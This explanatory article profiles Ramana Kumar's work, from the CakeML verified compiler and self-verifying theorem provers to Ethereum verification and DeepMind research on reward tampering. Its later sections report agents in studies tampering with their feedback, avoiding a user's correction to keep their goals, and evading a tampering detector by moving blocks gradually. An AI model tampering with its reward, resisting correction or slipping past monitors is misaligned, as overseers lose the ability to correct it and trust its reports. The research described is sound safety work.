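# Ramana Kumar: from verified compilers to AGI safety research at DeepMind

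## Kumar's career and the ideas it rests on

Ramana Kumar is a computer scientist from Australia who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets its specification. Kumar helped create CakeML, a programming language whose compiler comes with such a proof. From about 2018 Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Kumar has since returned to verification and works on programs that run on Ethereum, a public blockchain that works as a shared computer and holds large sums of its users' money.

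Compiler verification and AGI safety both require someone to state exactly what a system is supposed to do, which is often harder than it sounds.

### Specifications and proofs

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into the numbers a processor executes. In *CakeML*, a lecture to students at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, Kumar (2015) gave a toy example in which the constant 2 in the source code becomes the five bytes 184, 2, 0, 0, 0. On a common type of processor, those bytes are an instruction to put the number 2 in a particular slot. Compiling a whole program takes far more work. CakeML's compiler at that time took a program through twelve intermediate languages on the way to machine code, and a mistake at any stage could change what the program did.

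A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. One of the lecture's running examples is `map`, which applies a function to every item of a list, so that adding one to each item of [1, 2, 0] gives [2, 3, 1]. Something we would surely want of `map` is that the list it returns is as long as the list it receives:

length (map f l) = length l, for every function f and every list l.

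This is true, but it would be a poor full specification of `map`, because a program that returned the original list unchanged would also satisfy it.

Proving anything about a program also requires a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what every program in the language does. Much of it consists of routine rules. The rule for variables, for example, is to look the name up among the current definitions, return the value if there is one, and report an error if there isn't. Few programming languages have a formal semantics. Standard ML, the established language on which CakeML builds, is an exception, as Kumar (2016) pointed out in *Self-compilation and self-verification* when explaining the choice of language.

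A theorem prover is a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. The statement about lengths, for example, holds for the empty list, and if it holds for some list, it still holds after one more item is added to the front, so it holds for all lists. A person supplies roughly that argument, and the prover fills in the rest. In HOL4, the theorem prover behind CakeML, only a small core called the kernel can create theorems, and every other tool has to go through it. A bug in one of those tools can make a proof attempt fail, but it can't produce a false theorem. The kernel works in tiny steps. In one of the lecture's examples, working out the result of a loop that counts from 0 to 2 took two rewrites of the formula and 216 kernel steps.

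Kumar's dissertation opens by dividing the correctness of a system into two questions: is the proof valid, and "did we prove the right thing?" A theorem prover handles most of the first question but helps much less with the second, because a person still has to read the theorem and judge whether it is what everyone wanted to prove.

### Cambridge, Sydney and an early grant on AI

According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Dr. Ramana Kumar*, Kumar earned a first degree in computer science at the Australian National University in 2010 and a master's at Cambridge in 2011. Kumar stayed at Cambridge for a PhD at Peterhouse, on a Gates Cambridge scholarship that the trust lists under 2011. In a statement on the Gates Cambridge alumni page *Ramana Kumar*, Kumar called the work "mechanised logic", which involved putting mathematics into a form computers can check and building logical models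 of computer systems, usually to make them safer or more secure. One paper from 2011 applied formal verification to the system that monitors beam losses at the Large Hadron Collider.

Mike Gordon supervised the PhD, with Magnus Myreen as second supervisor. In the acknowledgements, Kumar thanks Scott Owens as a mentor and names Michael Norrish, Anthony Fox and Yong Kiam Tan among the CakeML team. Rob Arthan, another co-author, advised on the semantics of higher-order logic, the logic HOL4 uses. Kumar submitted the dissertation in May 2015. It presents a verified compiler and a verified core for a theorem prover, and it won the 2017 John C. Reynolds Doctoral Dissertation Award from SIGPLAN, the main professional body for programming-language research. In the award citation, the judges credited Kumar with "perhaps the first really convincing correctness proof" for the core of a prover of this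 type.

Kumar gave the UNSW lecture on 20 October 2015 using slides from Data61, the digital research arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Kumar's papers and talks over the next few years list both Data61 and UNSW as affiliations.

Kumar was in contact with people worried about advanced AI before any of these jobs. On 2 February 2011 Kumar posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, inviting people to a meetup in Cambridge. By December 2015 Kumar was also a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make very capable AI safe. In *New paper* (2015), MIRI announced a joint paper by Kumar and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, and thanked the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on large-scale risks from technology, for a grant to continue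 the work. The institute's grant record, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, lists Kumar, at Cambridge, as primary investigator, with a recommended amount of $36,750.

The grant paid for work on a puzzle about AI systems that improve themselves. Suppose an agent will build a successor only if it can first prove that the successor is safe. It can't work out every move the successor will make, since the successor may be the better reasoner. It may still know how the successor works, for instance that the successor never acts without first proving the action safe. To get from there to "the successor's actions are safe", the agent has to accept that whatever the successor proves is true. If both of them reason in the same formal system T, the agent needs the following principle as a theorem of T, for every statement φ:

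if T proves φ, then φ.

A result in logic called Löb's theorem rules this out. Whenever T proves that conditional for some φ, T also proves φ. A system that proved the conditional for every φ would therefore prove every statement, true or false, and would certify any action as safe.

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), a set of slides for a meeting at Asilomar in California, lists two partial solutions to the problem. One is a finite sequence of systems in which T100 trusts the proofs of T99, T99 trusts those of T98, and so on. The other, "model polymorphism", uses a variable where the sequence has a fixed number. Both already existed on paper, and the aim of the grant was to find out whether the details worked in a real theorem prover and how much labour that would take.

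The test bed was Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. Kumar and Fallenstein's agent had two parts. A sophisticated "suggester", which nobody has to trust, proposes an action together with a proof that the action is no worse than some default. A simple "verifier" checks the proof and takes the default if the check fails. By January 2017 they had formalised Botworld, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. One obstacle was the size of the suggester's proof, which had to include an internal copy of Botworld, because the running time of their existing tools grew faster than the number of definitions. They thought a self-improving Botworld agent looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected, about four person-years on top of the more than 25 already spent on CakeML and other groundwork.

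That is a lot of work for a toy agent in a toy world. Kumar and Fallenstein wrote that proofs about AI were premature because the specifications were still unclear. They asked for specifications before anything else on their closing slide.

### DeepMind

Much of Kumar's next work bears on that missing piece for AI systems that learn. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. For example, an agent in a maze might get one point at the exit and nothing elsewhere. It wanders at first, but after enough attempts it walks straight out without having been told the route.

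The reward serves the same purpose here as a specification does in verification, and it can go wrong in the same way as the statement about lengths. Suppose someone wants a robot to tidy a room and gives it a point for each toy it puts in the box. The robot can earn more points by tipping the box out and starting again than by finishing. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues explained part of the difficulty: users understand the task only implicitly, so they can't easily write the reward down. They proposed learning the reward from people instead.

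Kumar appears to have moved to DeepMind in 2018 or the first weeks of 2019. *Proof-Producing Synthesis of CakeML with I/O and Local State from Monadic HOL*, a 2018 paper by Ho, Abrahamsson, Kumar and colleagues, still lists Kumar's affiliation as Data61 and UNSW. In February 2019, when Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) published a joint essay on AI and human values, MIRI introduced Kumar as both a MIRI research associate and a DeepMind research scientist. Kumar may have started a little earlier than the 2018 paper suggests, because published affiliations can lag behind job changes. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), a Future of Life Institute profile, still describes Kumar as a Cambridge PhD student in September 2016, eleven months after the lecture on Data61 slides.

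The essay's co-author, Scott Garrabrant, was a research fellow at MIRI. At DeepMind, Kumar worked with Tom Everitt on causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what an agent can influence and what it has an incentive to influence. Kumar and Jonathan Uesato released two papers in 2020 on reward tampering, where an agent raises its reward by altering the process that produces it. With Victoria Krakovna, Kumar wrote a series of posts in 2021 and 2022, first on what it means for a system to optimise something and later on how a rapid gain in AI capabilities might defeat existing safety methods.

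The bibliographic database entry *Ramana Kumar* lists at least 46 papers from 2010 to 2024, and the later ones go well beyond these themes. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) is about why neural networks sometimes memorise their training examples and begin to get new examples right only after much more training. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) is about testing the most advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm.

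Kumar kept doing some verification work in these years. The 2017 slides list a self-verifying theorem prover called Candle as unfinished, and running newly supplied code inside a verified program as ongoing research. Kumar co-authored papers on both, which came out in 2022 and 2023.

The date Kumar left DeepMind is less certain. The last dated evidence of work with the DeepMind group is a post of 25 November 2022, written with Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Rohin Shah. The Foundation for Verified Software, established in 2026, describes Kumar as a former DeepMind researcher. The 2024 paper doesn't narrow this range, since people often leave before their papers appear, and neither does Kumar's ECOOP conference profile, which lists DeepMind as the affiliation but is undated. Kumar's side projects in between suggest a departure in 2023 or 2024, but this inference could be wrong.

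### Back to verification

The first of those projects dates from spring 2023 and concerns Rocket Pool, a service through which people pool ether, Ethereum's currency, to help run the network and earn a return. In the forum thread *April 2023 GMC Call for Grant Applications* (2023), Kumar proposed to model Rocket Pool and Ethereum in higher-order logic and prove at least one non-trivial property of the service. Kumar guessed the project would take six months and asked for 1,000 of Rocket Pool's own tokens, worth about $36,000 at that summer's price.

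The grants committee rejected the bid. A collaborator then helped Kumar resubmit it in Rocket Pool's *July 2023 GMC Call for Grant Applications* (2023) as a much smaller, $2,000 study of what such a model would involve and which parts of the service would be worth verifying.

A year later the idea had become a broader project called Verifereum, which aimed to build the tools for verifying any application on Ethereum. Kumar (2024) presented it to other HOL4 users in *Verifereum*, a talk on 1 July 2024, and mentioned "possibly starting a company" to offer verification as an alternative or a complement to security audits. Kumar's reasons for choosing Ethereum are almost the reverse of the 2017 complaint about AI. Ethereum is well specified, its programs are small because longer ones cost more to deploy, and mistakes are expensive because the programs hold large sums and are hard to change after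 release.

Kumar hadn't dropped the older interests entirely. Two more posts appeared on LessWrong that month, one about consent between parties of very unequal power and the other a dialogue on what it means for something to have a purpose.

Kumar is a board member of the Foundation for Verified Software, which promotes formal verification and free tools for it, and he leads its formal verification work. One of the foundation's goals is a verified compiler for Vyper, a programming language for Ethereum. Vyper's lead maintainer, Charles Cooper, co-founded the foundation.

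## Proving that compiled code does what the program says

A verified Vyper compiler would repeat on Ethereum what Kumar's dissertation did for CakeML in 2015. Kumar's two opening questions, whether a proof is valid and whether it proves the right thing, both get harder once a compiler is involved. People usually prove things about an algorithm expressed as mathematics, but the computer runs bytes that a compiler produced. If the compiler has a bug, the proof may not apply to the code that runs. The theorem prover that checked the proof is also a compiled program, so a compiler bug could affect it too.

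Kumar's main technique for closing this gap is proof-grounded bootstrapping, which means running a verified compiler on itself inside the theorem prover so that the proof also covers the resulting machine code.

### Compiling `map` inside the theorem prover

The dissertation introduces the steps with `map`, the list function from Kumar's Sydney lecture. Its definition in HOL4 is two equations:

map f [] = []

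map f (h::t) = f h :: map f t

Here h is the first item of the list, t is the rest, and :: puts an item on the front. HOL4 can calculate with these equations by replacing left-hand sides with right-hand sides, and every replacement goes through the kernel. Given `map length [[1; 1]; [2]; []]`, it produces a theorem that this equals [2; 1; 0], so running a function inside the prover also proves that the answer is right.

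So far `map` is only a mathematical function. A tool by Myreen and Owens translates its equations into a CakeML program with the same structure. In HOL4 this program is a piece of syntax that gets its meaning from CakeML's formal semantics, so the tool also proves a certificate theorem linking the program to the original function. By this theorem, running the CakeML declaration succeeds and defines a function called `map`. Given CakeML values that represent f and a list l, this function always finishes and returns a value that represents map f l.

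Now the compiler comes in. It is also a function in HOL4's logic, so HOL4 can calculate its output in the same way as it calculated [2; 1; 0]. The result is a theorem of this form:

compile (initial state, CakeML syntax for map) = (new state, [Jump …; Label …; PushInt 0; …])

The list on the right contains instructions in bytecode, the language of a simple imaginary machine. Kumar had already proved that, for every CakeML program, the compiler's bytecode does what the program's semantics requires. Together with the certificate theorem, that proof shows that this list of instructions implements `map`.

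Real processors don't run this bytecode, so a small second compiler replaces each bytecode instruction with a snippet of code for x86-64, a common type of processor. The team verified that compiler, along with the garbage collector and a few other low-level routines, by a more manual method.

### Compiling the compiler

Nothing in this procedure depends on the program being `map`. When Kumar put the compiler through it, the translation tool turned the compiler into 247 CakeML declarations, and HOL4 then calculated what the compiler outputs when those declarations are its input. Three theorems fit together at this point:

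- The correctness theorem: for every input program, the compiler's output behaves as the program should.
- The certificate theorem: the 247 declarations implement the compiler.
- The bootstrapping theorem: given those declarations, the compiler outputs this specific list of bytecode.

The list of bytecode therefore implements the compiler. Ordinarily, someone who verifies a compiler still needs an unverified compiler to turn it into executable code, and Kumar's method removes that step.

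The correctness theorem has to cover programs that never finish. Otherwise a compiler could turn an infinite loop into code that stops, and the theorem would still hold. Kumar therefore added a clock to the semantics of both the source language and the bytecode. In bytecode, "Tick" instructions count the clock down, and execution times out when it reaches zero. A source program that runs forever times out however high the clock starts, and Kumar proved that its bytecode does too. If the bytecode stopped after n ticks without a clock, it would finish in time with the clock started at n + 1, contradicting the proof. So the bytecode also runs forever.

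A compiler's correctness theorem applies only if the compiled code is loaded and run properly. To ensure this, the team packaged the compiler in a read-eval-print loop (REPL), a program that reads a declaration, compiles and runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. With the parser and type checker included, the bootstrapped part grew to 428 generated declarations.

According to the final theorem, an x86-64 machine that starts in the right state with the REPL's machine code in memory either eventually runs out of memory or behaves as CakeML's semantics requires. In the second case, it produces the right output and stops if and only if the session should end. The exception for memory is a gap, since a REPL that ran out of memory on every program would satisfy the theorem. This gap is hard to avoid because CakeML's semantics has no memory limit, while every computer has one.

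Owens worked on CakeML's semantics and type system, Norrish on the verified parser, and Myreen on translation into CakeML and the machine code that implements the bytecode. Kumar worked on compilation to bytecode and the top-level theorems needed for bootstrapping. He says these divisions weren't strict. By 2015 the project had roughly 100,000 lines of definitions, proof scripts and proof automation.

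### What the proof leaves to trust

A verified system's trusted computing base is everything that must be trusted without proof for the system to behave correctly. CakeML's no longer includes the compiler or the runtime, but it still includes several other things.

The guarantee that the compiled code behaves correctly depends on a mathematical model of the processor. The model covers only some of the instructions available to ordinary programs, treats memory as one flat block, and assumes that the program can read and write characters. The guarantee also depends on a C program of about 30 lines that puts the verified code in place and starts it. An ordinary, unverified C compiler compiles this wrapper, so a C compiler still has a role, although a much smaller one. The hardware, the operating system, HOL4, and the step of copying the finished bytes out of the theorem also have to work.

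In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed why the tools matter by describing a compiler with a hidden Trojan horse. Whenever the compiler recognises its own source code, it adds the Trojan horse to the new version. The source code looks clean, and recompiling it with the contaminated compiler doesn't remove the Trojan horse.

Kumar answers that HOL4 compiles CakeML's compiler by logical inference, so no existing compiler executable is involved. An attacker would have to contaminate HOL4 instead, perhaps making it swap in malicious bytes when someone exports the result. Kumar's proposed defence is to export the proof and check it with other provers. In 2015 this was mostly a plan, because the proofs were too large to export with the tools available. But the approach makes the attack harder, because many independent checkers can verify the same proof.

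In a later short paper, from Kumar's time at Data61, Kumar, Mullen and colleagues argued that theorem provers require logical inference for every theorem but relax that standard when turning verified algorithms into code. CakeML showed that provers for higher-order logic could do better, and Kumar and colleagues thought the same was achievable for Coq, another widely used prover.

### Can a theorem prover verify itself?

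The second half of the dissertation is about the prover. Building on earlier work by John Harrison, Kumar defined the meaning of higher-order logic in terms of sets. Each type stands for a non-empty set and each term for a member of one. Kumar then proved the logic sound, meaning that anything its rules can derive is true in every model of the axioms. Definitions needed some care because real provers let users define new types and constants, and a bad definition could introduce a contradiction. The work also revealed several errors in an older formal description of the logic, which its maintainers have since corrected.

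Soundness gives a short proof that the logic is consistent, provided that its axioms have a model. The statement x = y, where x and y can each be true or false, fails when x is true and y is false. Soundness means that any statement the rules derive holds for every choice of x and y, so the rules can't derive this one. An inconsistent logic can derive every statement, so this logic is consistent.

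Kumar and Myreen then wrote a prover kernel that follows these rules, modelling it on the kernel of HOL Light, a relative of HOL4. They proved that it creates only theorems the rules allow, and translated it into CakeML. Myreen worked mainly on the kernel functions and Kumar on the semantics and soundness.

Kumar did all of this inside higher-order logic, which can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The results stay within that limit. One is that the logic is consistent without its axiom of infinity, which guarantees that an infinite type exists. The other covers the full logic but also assumes that a certain very large infinite set exists. Kumar compares this to textbooks that prove first-order logic sound inside set theory, which is accepted practice.

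It's a good reply to the charge that the project is impossible. It is less convincing to someone who doubts higher-order logic itself, since that person has no reason to accept the same logic with a stronger assumption added. Kumar also concedes that an unsound prover could wrongly approve a proof of its own correctness. The practical reason for doing the work is that it finds bugs and forces people to be clear about what the prover is supposed to do.

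In 2015 only the kernel was verified. Candle is a complete prover, a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML and accepts the same style of input. Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025), in *Candle*, describe a proof, reaching down to the machine code, that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. Because a user can always write a program that prints "1 = 2", the guarantee applies only to a special output channel that the kernel controls, as CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains. The team proved this in HOL4, so one prover was used to verify another. Kumar's original plan for self-verification also involved replaying the proof in the verified prover.

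### Trusting a successor's proofs

The formal copy of higher-order logic inside itself had another use. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, applied it to the puzzle of an agent that must trust its successor's proofs. Their example is an operating system that may replace itself with any new version that comes with a proof of safety, even one with a different replacement mechanism. Verifying it requires a step from "this is provable" to "this is true", and they could justify that step only by assuming one more large infinite set outside the proof than the proof itself assumes. With a fixed supply of such sets, the system would eventually have to stop updating. They got around this by counting updates. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Their principle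 is then:

if it is provable that, for all t, t large sets imply Safe(t, v), then for all t, t + 1 large sets imply Safe(t, v).

Each update uses up one large set but also leaves one fewer update to account for, so every version can use the same principle. This requires assuming that nested collections of these sets exist for every number t, which is a strong assumption but not an unusual one in set theory. MIRI wanted the experiment because theory alone might give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie. The most important difficulty came from polymorphism, which lets a single definition like `map` work on lists of any type. Implementing the method took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

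### The same task on Ethereum

Ethereum has the same layers as CakeML. People write contracts, which are programs that hold and move money, in a language such as Vyper. A compiler turns them into bytecode for the Ethereum virtual machine (EVM), a computer that the whole network simulates.

Kumar's Verifereum project includes a formal semantics for the EVM in HOL4 and a proof that execution under it always stops, because every step uses some of a limited fee called gas. Card and Marmsoler built a separate model in another prover, Isabelle/HOL, and checked it on 25,000 cases from Ethereum's official test suite.

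A verified Vyper compiler needs a semantics for Vyper too. Verifereum's *Vyper-HOL* defines one for part of the language as an interpreter, a function in logic that takes a program and the machine's state and computes the result. HOL4 can run this function on examples and prove theorems about it.

CakeML's semantics needed a clock because CakeML programs can run forever. Vyper leaves out recursion and infinite loops to keep costs predictable, according to its documentation, so its programs always stop. Verifereum used this to prove that the interpreter always terminates, without relying on gas. A function can't call itself, even indirectly, so chains of calls must end, and every loop has an explicit limit in the program. The proof doesn't yet cover calls to other contracts, which the interpreter can't handle. Verifereum plans to pass those to its EVM model, where gas guarantees that they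 stop.

The team ran the interpreter on Vyper's own tests to check whether it matches Vyper as people use it. By December 2025 it passed the section on compiling and running contracts, except for tests that need features it lacks. The work also revealed that Vyper's documentation was unclear about what can go on the left side of an assignment. The left side can look like any expression, but `foo(x)[9] = 1` is invalid, so the formal syntax has a separate category for valid assignment targets.

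In July 2025 Verifereum still listed many limitations. One was that adding 256-bit integers could overflow because the interpreter lacked the necessary checks. A compiler proof based on that version could have been valid for the language as the interpreter defined it, but not for the actual language.

The largest omission in the December version is calls between contracts, which many financial services on Ethereum depend on. Parsing, type-checking, modules and some mathematical and cryptographic functions are missing too, so the tests rely on outside software to prepare each program. The interpreter also lacks the checks that stop someone from re-entering a contract before an earlier call has finished, so a compiler proof based on this semantics wouldn't cover them.

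The verified compiler is unfinished. In the April 2026 talk *Formal Verification and the Holy Grail of Software Correctness*, Cooper presented the Vyper model as making such a compiler possible. As of June 2026, Vyper's *Deep Verification* describes the compiler proof as "in active development" and adds that no widely deployed contract language has a complete chain of proofs from source to bytecode. People can already prove properties of Vyper contracts at the source level, but they still have to trust the compiler.

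The Foundation for Verified Software's undated web page could give a different impression, because it shows the words "STATUS verified" near a theorem that compiled Vyper code always behaves like its source. The page includes no proof of the theorem. It also presents as a corollary that no reachable state violates safety. This doesn't follow, because a correct compiler will still compile a contract that lets anyone withdraw everyone's money. Ruling that out takes a separate proof about the contract.

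The foundation also claims that the cost of verification has fallen from $1,000 a line to "near-zero", and cites this as a reason to act now. The page has no measurements to support either figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but AI is clearly changing who can do this work. CakeML and its groundwork had taken more than 25 person-years by 2017. In May 2026, Levine announced a paper on Axon, a verified compiler made with the theorem prover Lean and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (Levine, 2026, *Paper*). AI is well suited to writing proofs because a small kernel can check them, however unreliable their author. But the kernel would still have accepted a valid proof about the July 2025 semantics for Vyper, despite the overflow bug in those semantics.

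## Keeping a learning agent from tampering with its feedback

The overflow bug in Vyper's semantics was a mistake in a specification, and it stayed the same until someone fixed it. A learning agent's reward may be less stable, because the agent can sometimes change it. When the tidying robot tips out its toy box to earn the same points again, it is exploiting a badly written reward. Reward tampering would be getting into the computer that counts the toys and editing the count.

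Even a perfect reward has to come from some machine or person that a capable agent may be able to influence, so writing a better reward doesn't prevent tampering. Between 2019 and 2022, Kumar and others at DeepMind studied when an agent has a reason to tamper and how to train agents that don't.

### Drawing an agent's incentives

Causal influence diagrams, the incentive graphs that Kumar worked on with Tom Everitt, use squares for decisions, diamonds for quantities the agent tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

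For the robot, draw a square for its action, a circle for the room afterwards, another circle for the counting program afterwards, and a diamond for the reward. The action can affect the room and the program, and both affect the reward, so there are two routes from the square to the diamond:

action → room → reward

action → counting program → reward

The agent can affect its reward through the room, by tidying, or through the program, by tampering. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a route from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. If a designer can remove the arrow from the program to the reward, that also removes the incentive to tamper. A diagram can't prove that an incentive exists, though, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* depend on another.

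Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the main proposals for safe AGI in this notation so that people could compare them. Two of the proposals have an agent learn what a person wants. In reward modelling, the person's feedback trains a model that sets the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person's actual preferences set the reward, which the agent never sees and has to infer from what the person does. Of the two, only reward modelling lets the agent's actions affect the reward through the feedback.

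The diagrams also cover systems that only answer questions. A system that forecasts share prices might predict that a company will become worthless, which could scare off investors and make the prediction come true. One proposed fix is to score the forecast by what would happen if nobody read it, so that the answer can no longer affect the score by changing the world.

Some proposals were hard to draw in this notation. Everitt and colleagues couldn't naturally draw a large collection of separate AI services as one agent. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which took up the same agenda, says that diagrams for "indifference methods" were much harder to draw than expected. These methods aim to stop an agent from caring whether people interrupt or correct it.

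### Two kinds of tampering and their remedies

Everitt and Marcus Hutter applied the diagrams to reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and Kumar and Krakovna are co-authors of the 2021 revision. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. The robot that edits the counting program changes the function. A self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived leaves the function alone but feeds it false information.

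Their running example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first and is corrected only if the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on two switches that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function, so that rewriting the function earns nothing by itself. But an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour has a reason to prevent it, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. The safer version plans as if its present goals will last, so it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. This argument assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and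 that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on later versions of the function. The first assumption fails if, for instance, other people can read the function, because the agent may then want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Another remedy is to treat the correct reward as a fact about the user that the agent has to learn. The agent can't change that fact, but the designer has to specify how feedback relates to it, including feedback the agent may have corrupted. The agent can't learn this relationship from data because it never observes the correct reward. A variant avoids this problem by using the reward function the user *would* have supplied if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, but it assumes that the agent can estimate what would have happened. Both versions give the agent an incentive to get more information about the user's wishes,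 which it could do through forceful interrogation.

One way to handle false inputs is to base the reward on the full history of the agent's actions and observations. If any fixed policy does the task reliably, some history-based reward can pick it out. This assumption is weak, but the result is not very useful because it is usually easier to program the policy directly than to write a reward that picks out only that policy.

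The other option is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs. A picture of a diamond taped over the camera earns nothing if the agent knows it is a picture. The reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done. The agent also must plan without considering how its model of the world might change, or it may try to stop people from updating the model.

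These remedies remove a reason to tamper, so they should hold however capable the agent becomes, unlike a lock or password. But the paper's arguments are about ideal agents, and its assumptions may hold only partly in practice. Everitt and colleagues named practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

### Feedback the agent can pick up and carry

Ordinary simulators aren't much use for studying tampering, because the reward reaches the agent through a channel outside the simulated world. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put that channel inside the world. An agent moves around a 3D room collecting apples, and its feedback is the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

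Kumar and colleagues compared three agents. The first learned from the reward for each apple, but it ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them to new positions. The second learned by imitating demonstrations, and it gathered apples and left the blocks alone. The third received a score for how good each action was in the long run and tried only to maximise the next score. It gathered apples until its path took it near a block, then picked up the block.

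### Why decoupled approval works

That last agent learns from approval. A supervisor scores an action with its long-term consequences in mind, so the agent doesn't have to plan beyond the next score. It has no reason to seek out chances to tamper, but it still tampers when one arises. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove this remaining incentive. Their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks for feedback on the other.

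Suppose an agent chooses between "work", with a true approval of 1, and "tamper", with a true approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback is shown. The agent starts out picking each action with probability 1/2. Policy-gradient training adjusts each action's logit, a number that makes the action more likely as it increases. At these probabilities, ignoring the learning rate, feedback about "tamper" changes the "tamper" logit by half the feedback, and feedback about "work" changes it by minus half the feedback.

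If the feedback is about the action taken, the expected change is:

1/2 × (10 × 1/2) + 1/2 × (1 × −1/2) = +2.25

So training makes tampering more likely. With decoupling there are four equally likely cases:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Feedback shown | Change to "tamper" logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| work | work | 1 | −0.5 |
| work | tamper | 0 | 0 |
| tamper | work | 11 | −5.5 |
| tamper | tamper | 10 | +5 |

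The average is −0.25, the same as it would be without corruption. When the agent tampers, the extra 10 is as likely to go to a question about working as to one about tampering, so the two effects cancel. Uesato and colleagues proved this for any policy. The corruption adds its average multiplied by the average gradient of the query's log-probability, and that average gradient is always zero because probabilities sum to one. The individual updates still get noisier, as the 5.5 shows.

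The proof works only if the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. If tampering instead adds 10 only to feedback about tampering, the third row has feedback of 1 and a change of −0.5, and the average becomes +1, so training favours tampering again. An assistant that puts its user in a good mood might raise every score, but one that convinces its user that persuasion is good raises the score of the action it took.

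Even then, decoupling helps if tampering is rare. If the agent tampers with probability p, the average change in this last example is p(1 − p)(10p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.1. Without decoupling it is 9p(1 − p), which is positive however rare tampering is. Uesato and colleagues thought their condition was too strong for many real settings. They suspected that a similar guarantee might hold more generally but didn't prove it.

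They tested the method in a REALab task where small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
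| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning, the other training method, estimates a value for each action instead of directly adjusting the action's probability. The 6% in the bottom row is probably accidental, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks. Decoupled policy gradients matched that figure. Much of the reduction in tampering came from replacing ordinary reward with approval, and decoupling cut the remaining tampering by at least half.

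The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The good results came from experiments in which the "supervisor" was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was far better than a person could be expected to give. The agents also needed around 100 million steps of experience, far too many for human feedback.

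### How to tell whether something is an agent

Before drawing an incentive diagram, someone has to decide which part of a system is the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed settling this by experiment. It defines an agent as something that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't do anything differently if the pipe were wider.

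Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse chooses right. If the cheese is moved mostly to the left and the mouse has time to learn, it switches to left. It also switches if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The mouse's choice counts as a decision because it adapts to these changes.

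In a further test to find the mouse's goal, its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese.

Whether a system is an agent on this definition depends on where its boundaries are drawn. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone swapped the heater for a cooler. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently for a cooler. Likewise, a reinforcement learning process is an agent, but the fixed policy it produces usually isn't.

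The test also exposed a problem with the earlier diagrams. Everitt and others had proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its user, and their diagram showed no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model learned from past clicks, it already reflects how people change after seeing recommendations, and the system's policy will depend on this. The same diagram fits the system whether or not the model learned this way. Kenton and colleagues concluded that such analysis is reliable only when each part of the system, apart from the agent's decisions, works independently of how the other parts work.

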